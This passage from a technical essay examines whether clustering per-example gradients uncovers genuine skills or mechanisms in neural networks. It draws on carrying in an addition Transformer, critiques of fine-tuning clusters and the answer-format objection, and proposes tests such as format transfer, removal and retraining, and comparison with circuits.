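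Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a small Transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves of the output digits largely separated them by position (thousands, hundreds, tens and units). It didn't find carrying, the skill of adding 1 when the column to the right reaches 10 or more. The table shows the highest share of carries in any cluster, and the share of clusters whose sharpest change came after the average loss had flattened out:

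| What the clustering uses | Highest share of carries | Clusters with a late, hidden change |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Change in loss, split by single parameters | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Change in loss, split by POLCA directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

With random digits, 45% of additions carry into the tens column and about half into the hundreds column, so a cluster with 51% carries barely separates additions that carry from those that don't. The 97.3% figure comes from the best of many clusters, and a method that produces more clusters has more chances of a high score. But the result probably isn't luck, since a cluster from only the second direction already contained 90% carries, and it included carries into different columns.

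This is some of the best evidence that groups based on gradients can match a real ability. Answers with and without a carry are both single digits, so answer format can't explain the group. However, the method uses measurements taken every 20 steps throughout training, so the result doesn't show that clustering gradients from one checkpoint, as most fine-tuning methods do, would also find carrying.

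Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster that they could describe with one or two parts of speech. In one cluster, the model predicted "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Two others contained noun phrases with similar grammar. One had phrases that renamed the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and the other included items in lists. Along one direction, the loss on one of these two clusters tended to fall when the loss on the other rose, so the model seemed to be learning to distinguish the two constructions.

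The researchers chose the final labels by reading the ten examples nearest the middle of each cluster. Labelling random groups of the same sizes would show how often a simple description fits by chance. Kangaslahti and colleagues warn that a direction of high curvature could still mix several concepts. The method is also hard to scale because it needs frequent checkpoints and repeated curvature calculations.

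### The evidence from fine-tuning clusters

For fine-tuning data, the evidence that clusters are skills is mostly indirect. Sridharan and colleagues support their claim with the characteristic words of each cluster, which they ranked with TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are common in one cluster and rare in the others. These are the three lists that don't clearly match a single source:

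| Characteristic words | Possible skill | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|
| explain, because, however, example | Giving explanations | Long answers in prose |
| function, return, if, price, calculate | Step-by-step calculation in both code and finance | Programming exercises about prices |
| prime, matrix, array, loop | Algorithmic reasoning about mathematics | Programming exercises about mathematics |

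Sridharan and colleagues interpret the second and third lists much as shown in the middle column, but the lists don't rule out the explanations in the right column. For example, "return" is a command in code and a profit in finance, and a word count doesn't distinguish the two. Still, the clusters combine examples from different sources, so something other than the source must affect the grouping. Reading the finance examples that were grouped with code would better show what they have in common with it.

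At best, word lists show that people could name a cluster. GradientSpace offers better evidence, but for a different claim, that training on some examples in a cluster helps with the others. Its experts were more accurate than experts trained on clusters of text embeddings. In ELREA, however, random groups did almost as well as gradient clusters, so even this benefit is uncertain.

The recovery of teacher labels and Rosser's steering tests are also ambiguous, because neither separates an ability from the style or form of the answers. The evidence from fine-tuning supports a shared benefit in some cases, but there is much less evidence for shared mechanisms.

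### The answer-format objection

Kim and colleagues found that gradients align by answer format, which is a serious problem for interpreting clusters as skills. A cluster of multiple-choice questions could be highly coherent and useful for training even if the questions require no common ability except choosing a letter.

Following a format can reasonably be called a skill if "skill" means only a shared benefit from training, but that definition makes the claim much less interesting. The carrying result supports the claim better, because it shows that gradients contain information about abilities even when the format is constant. Kim and colleagues' figures are also consistent with this, since different tasks in the same class of format were only partly aligned. Clusters of mixed data still need a check for format before anyone calls them skills.

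### Different checkpoints and different numbers of groups

It seems odd to call a cluster a skill if it disappears at the next checkpoint or when the number of clusters changes from 10 to 20. Song and colleagues found that gradient similarities were very stable during training for averages over whole categories, but there is less evidence for individual examples.

Some change in the groups is expected, because networks can learn the same task in different ways. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on a simple task and a harder one that builds on it. When the harder task was 1.1 times as common as the simple one, the networks learned the simple task first. When it was five times as common, they mostly learned the harder task first, without building on the simple one. The skills they learned therefore depended on the proportions of the training data as well as the tasks. Groups that differ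 between two models, or between two stages of training, may each be correct, but a claim that a cluster is a skill then applies only to one model at one time.

A change in K can also be harmless if skills have parts. Suppose one run produces 10 groups and another produces 20. If almost every member of each small group falls within the same large group, the small groups may be parts of broader skills, as adding fractions is part of arithmetic. If the small groups are split across the large ones, at least one set of boundaries is probably arbitrary. This check is informative only if the two runs are independent, because average-linkage clustering always produces nested groups, even from random data.

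### Examples that need several skills

Some examples need several skills, but ordinary clustering puts each in only one group. POLCA, Minniti and colleagues' method and Rosser's sparse dictionary avoid this problem by letting groups overlap. The problem remains for GradientSpace and ELREA, which train each example with only one group.

Letting groups overlap makes it easier to mistake noise for patterns, because the method can explain each example with many combinations of groups. Most of Rosser's 500 atoms had low coherence. Overlapping groups therefore need at least as much checking on new data as ordinary clusters.

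### Similar gradients from different mechanisms

Even coherent and stable clusters might not reflect mechanisms. A tiny network shows why. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three weights:

output = w × (u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)

Let u₁ and u₂ be 2 and w be 0.5. The input (1, 0) uses u₁ and the input (0, 1) uses u₂, so in the first layer the two inputs take entirely different routes. The output is 1 for both. If the correct answer is 0 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradients with respect to (u₁, u₂, w) are:

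| Input | Correct answer | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0, 2) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0.5, 2) |
| (1, 0) | 2 | (−0.5, 0, −2) |

The top two gradients have a cosine of 0.94 because the weight that both inputs share dominates the gradient. The examples in the top and bottom rows have the same input, so the network performs the same calculation for both, but their gradients have a cosine of −1. Gradient similarity alone therefore can't establish whether two examples use the same mechanism.

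The natural reply is to compare gradients one layer at a time. Using only u₁ and u₂, the cosine between the first two examples is 0, which correctly separates the routes. Leaving out the embedding and unembedding tables applies the same idea. But in a large model nobody knows in advance which layers separate the mechanisms, so comparing by layer makes the claim more plausible but doesn't prove it. The mechanism doesn't matter to a developer who only wants groups of examples that help each other in training.

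### Testing transfer to a new format

Testing a cluster's members in a format that the cluster doesn't contain would show whether training on it teaches more than the format. Suppose a cluster contains fraction problems with lettered answers. A researcher could set aside 100 of them and make a second version of each that asks for the number itself. One copy of the model would then train on the rest of the cluster, and another on the same number of lettered questions from other clusters. These invented results show how to read the outcome:

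| Training data | Gain with lettered answers | Gain with written numbers |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster | 12 points | 8 points |
| Other lettered questions | 9 points | 1 point |

The cluster's advantage is only 3 points with lettered answers, because the model learns the format from both sets of training data. The advantage rises to 7 points with written numbers, which must come from something other than learning the format. If both gains in the last column had been 1 point, the model would have learned little from the cluster except how to choose a letter.

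The 7 points could still come from the subject matter, since training on any fraction problems might help. Training a third copy of the model on a group of lettered questions with similar text embeddings would show whether the gradients contain information that the text doesn't.

### Removing a cluster and retraining

A researcher could also apply the auditor's removal test to every cluster, retraining without each one and measuring the loss on unseen examples from all the clusters. If the clusters are separate skills, removing one should mainly hurt performance on unseen examples from that cluster, and hurt it more than removing the same number of random examples in the same format. With ten clusters and three random seeds, this takes 30 runs, plus 30 for the controls and three with all the data, which is practical for small adapters.

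Clusters could still correspond to skills even if removing one harms performance on another. If removing addition problems harms multiplication but removing multiplication problems doesn't harm addition, addition may be a prerequisite for multiplication, as in Minniti and colleagues' theory. If removing either set harms performance on the other, that would suggest the boundary between the clusters is arbitrary.

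If leaving a cluster out of training doesn't damage an ability, the result is harder to interpret. The model may have had the ability before fine-tuning, or another cluster may teach the same thing. The test therefore works best for abilities that the starting model lacks, or with small models trained from scratch. Even then, it measures how much training on the examples helps and can't show whether they share a mechanism.

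### Comparing clusters with circuits

The most direct way to test whether the groups correspond to mechanisms is to compare them with circuits, which are sets of network components that interpretability researchers have found to carry out a computation together. A researcher would disable each circuit, record which examples the network then does worse on, and check whether the gradient clusters divide the examples the same way. The researcher should do the clustering without using any knowledge of the circuits.

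Induction would be a good first test case, since its circuit is well known and the gradient method seemed to have difficulty with it. For example, a model can predict "time" after "Once upon a" because it has memorised the phrase, or after an unusual phrase because "time" followed that phrase earlier in the text. Disabling the induction heads should harm the second prediction much more than the first, which would confirm that the two use different mechanisms.

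The researcher could collect many such pairs for different words and cluster their gradients. If the clusters correspond to mechanisms, examples where the model copies a word should share a cluster whatever the word is, and the two ways of predicting "time" should fall in different clusters. If every "time" falls in the same cluster however the model predicted it, the clusters group examples by output.
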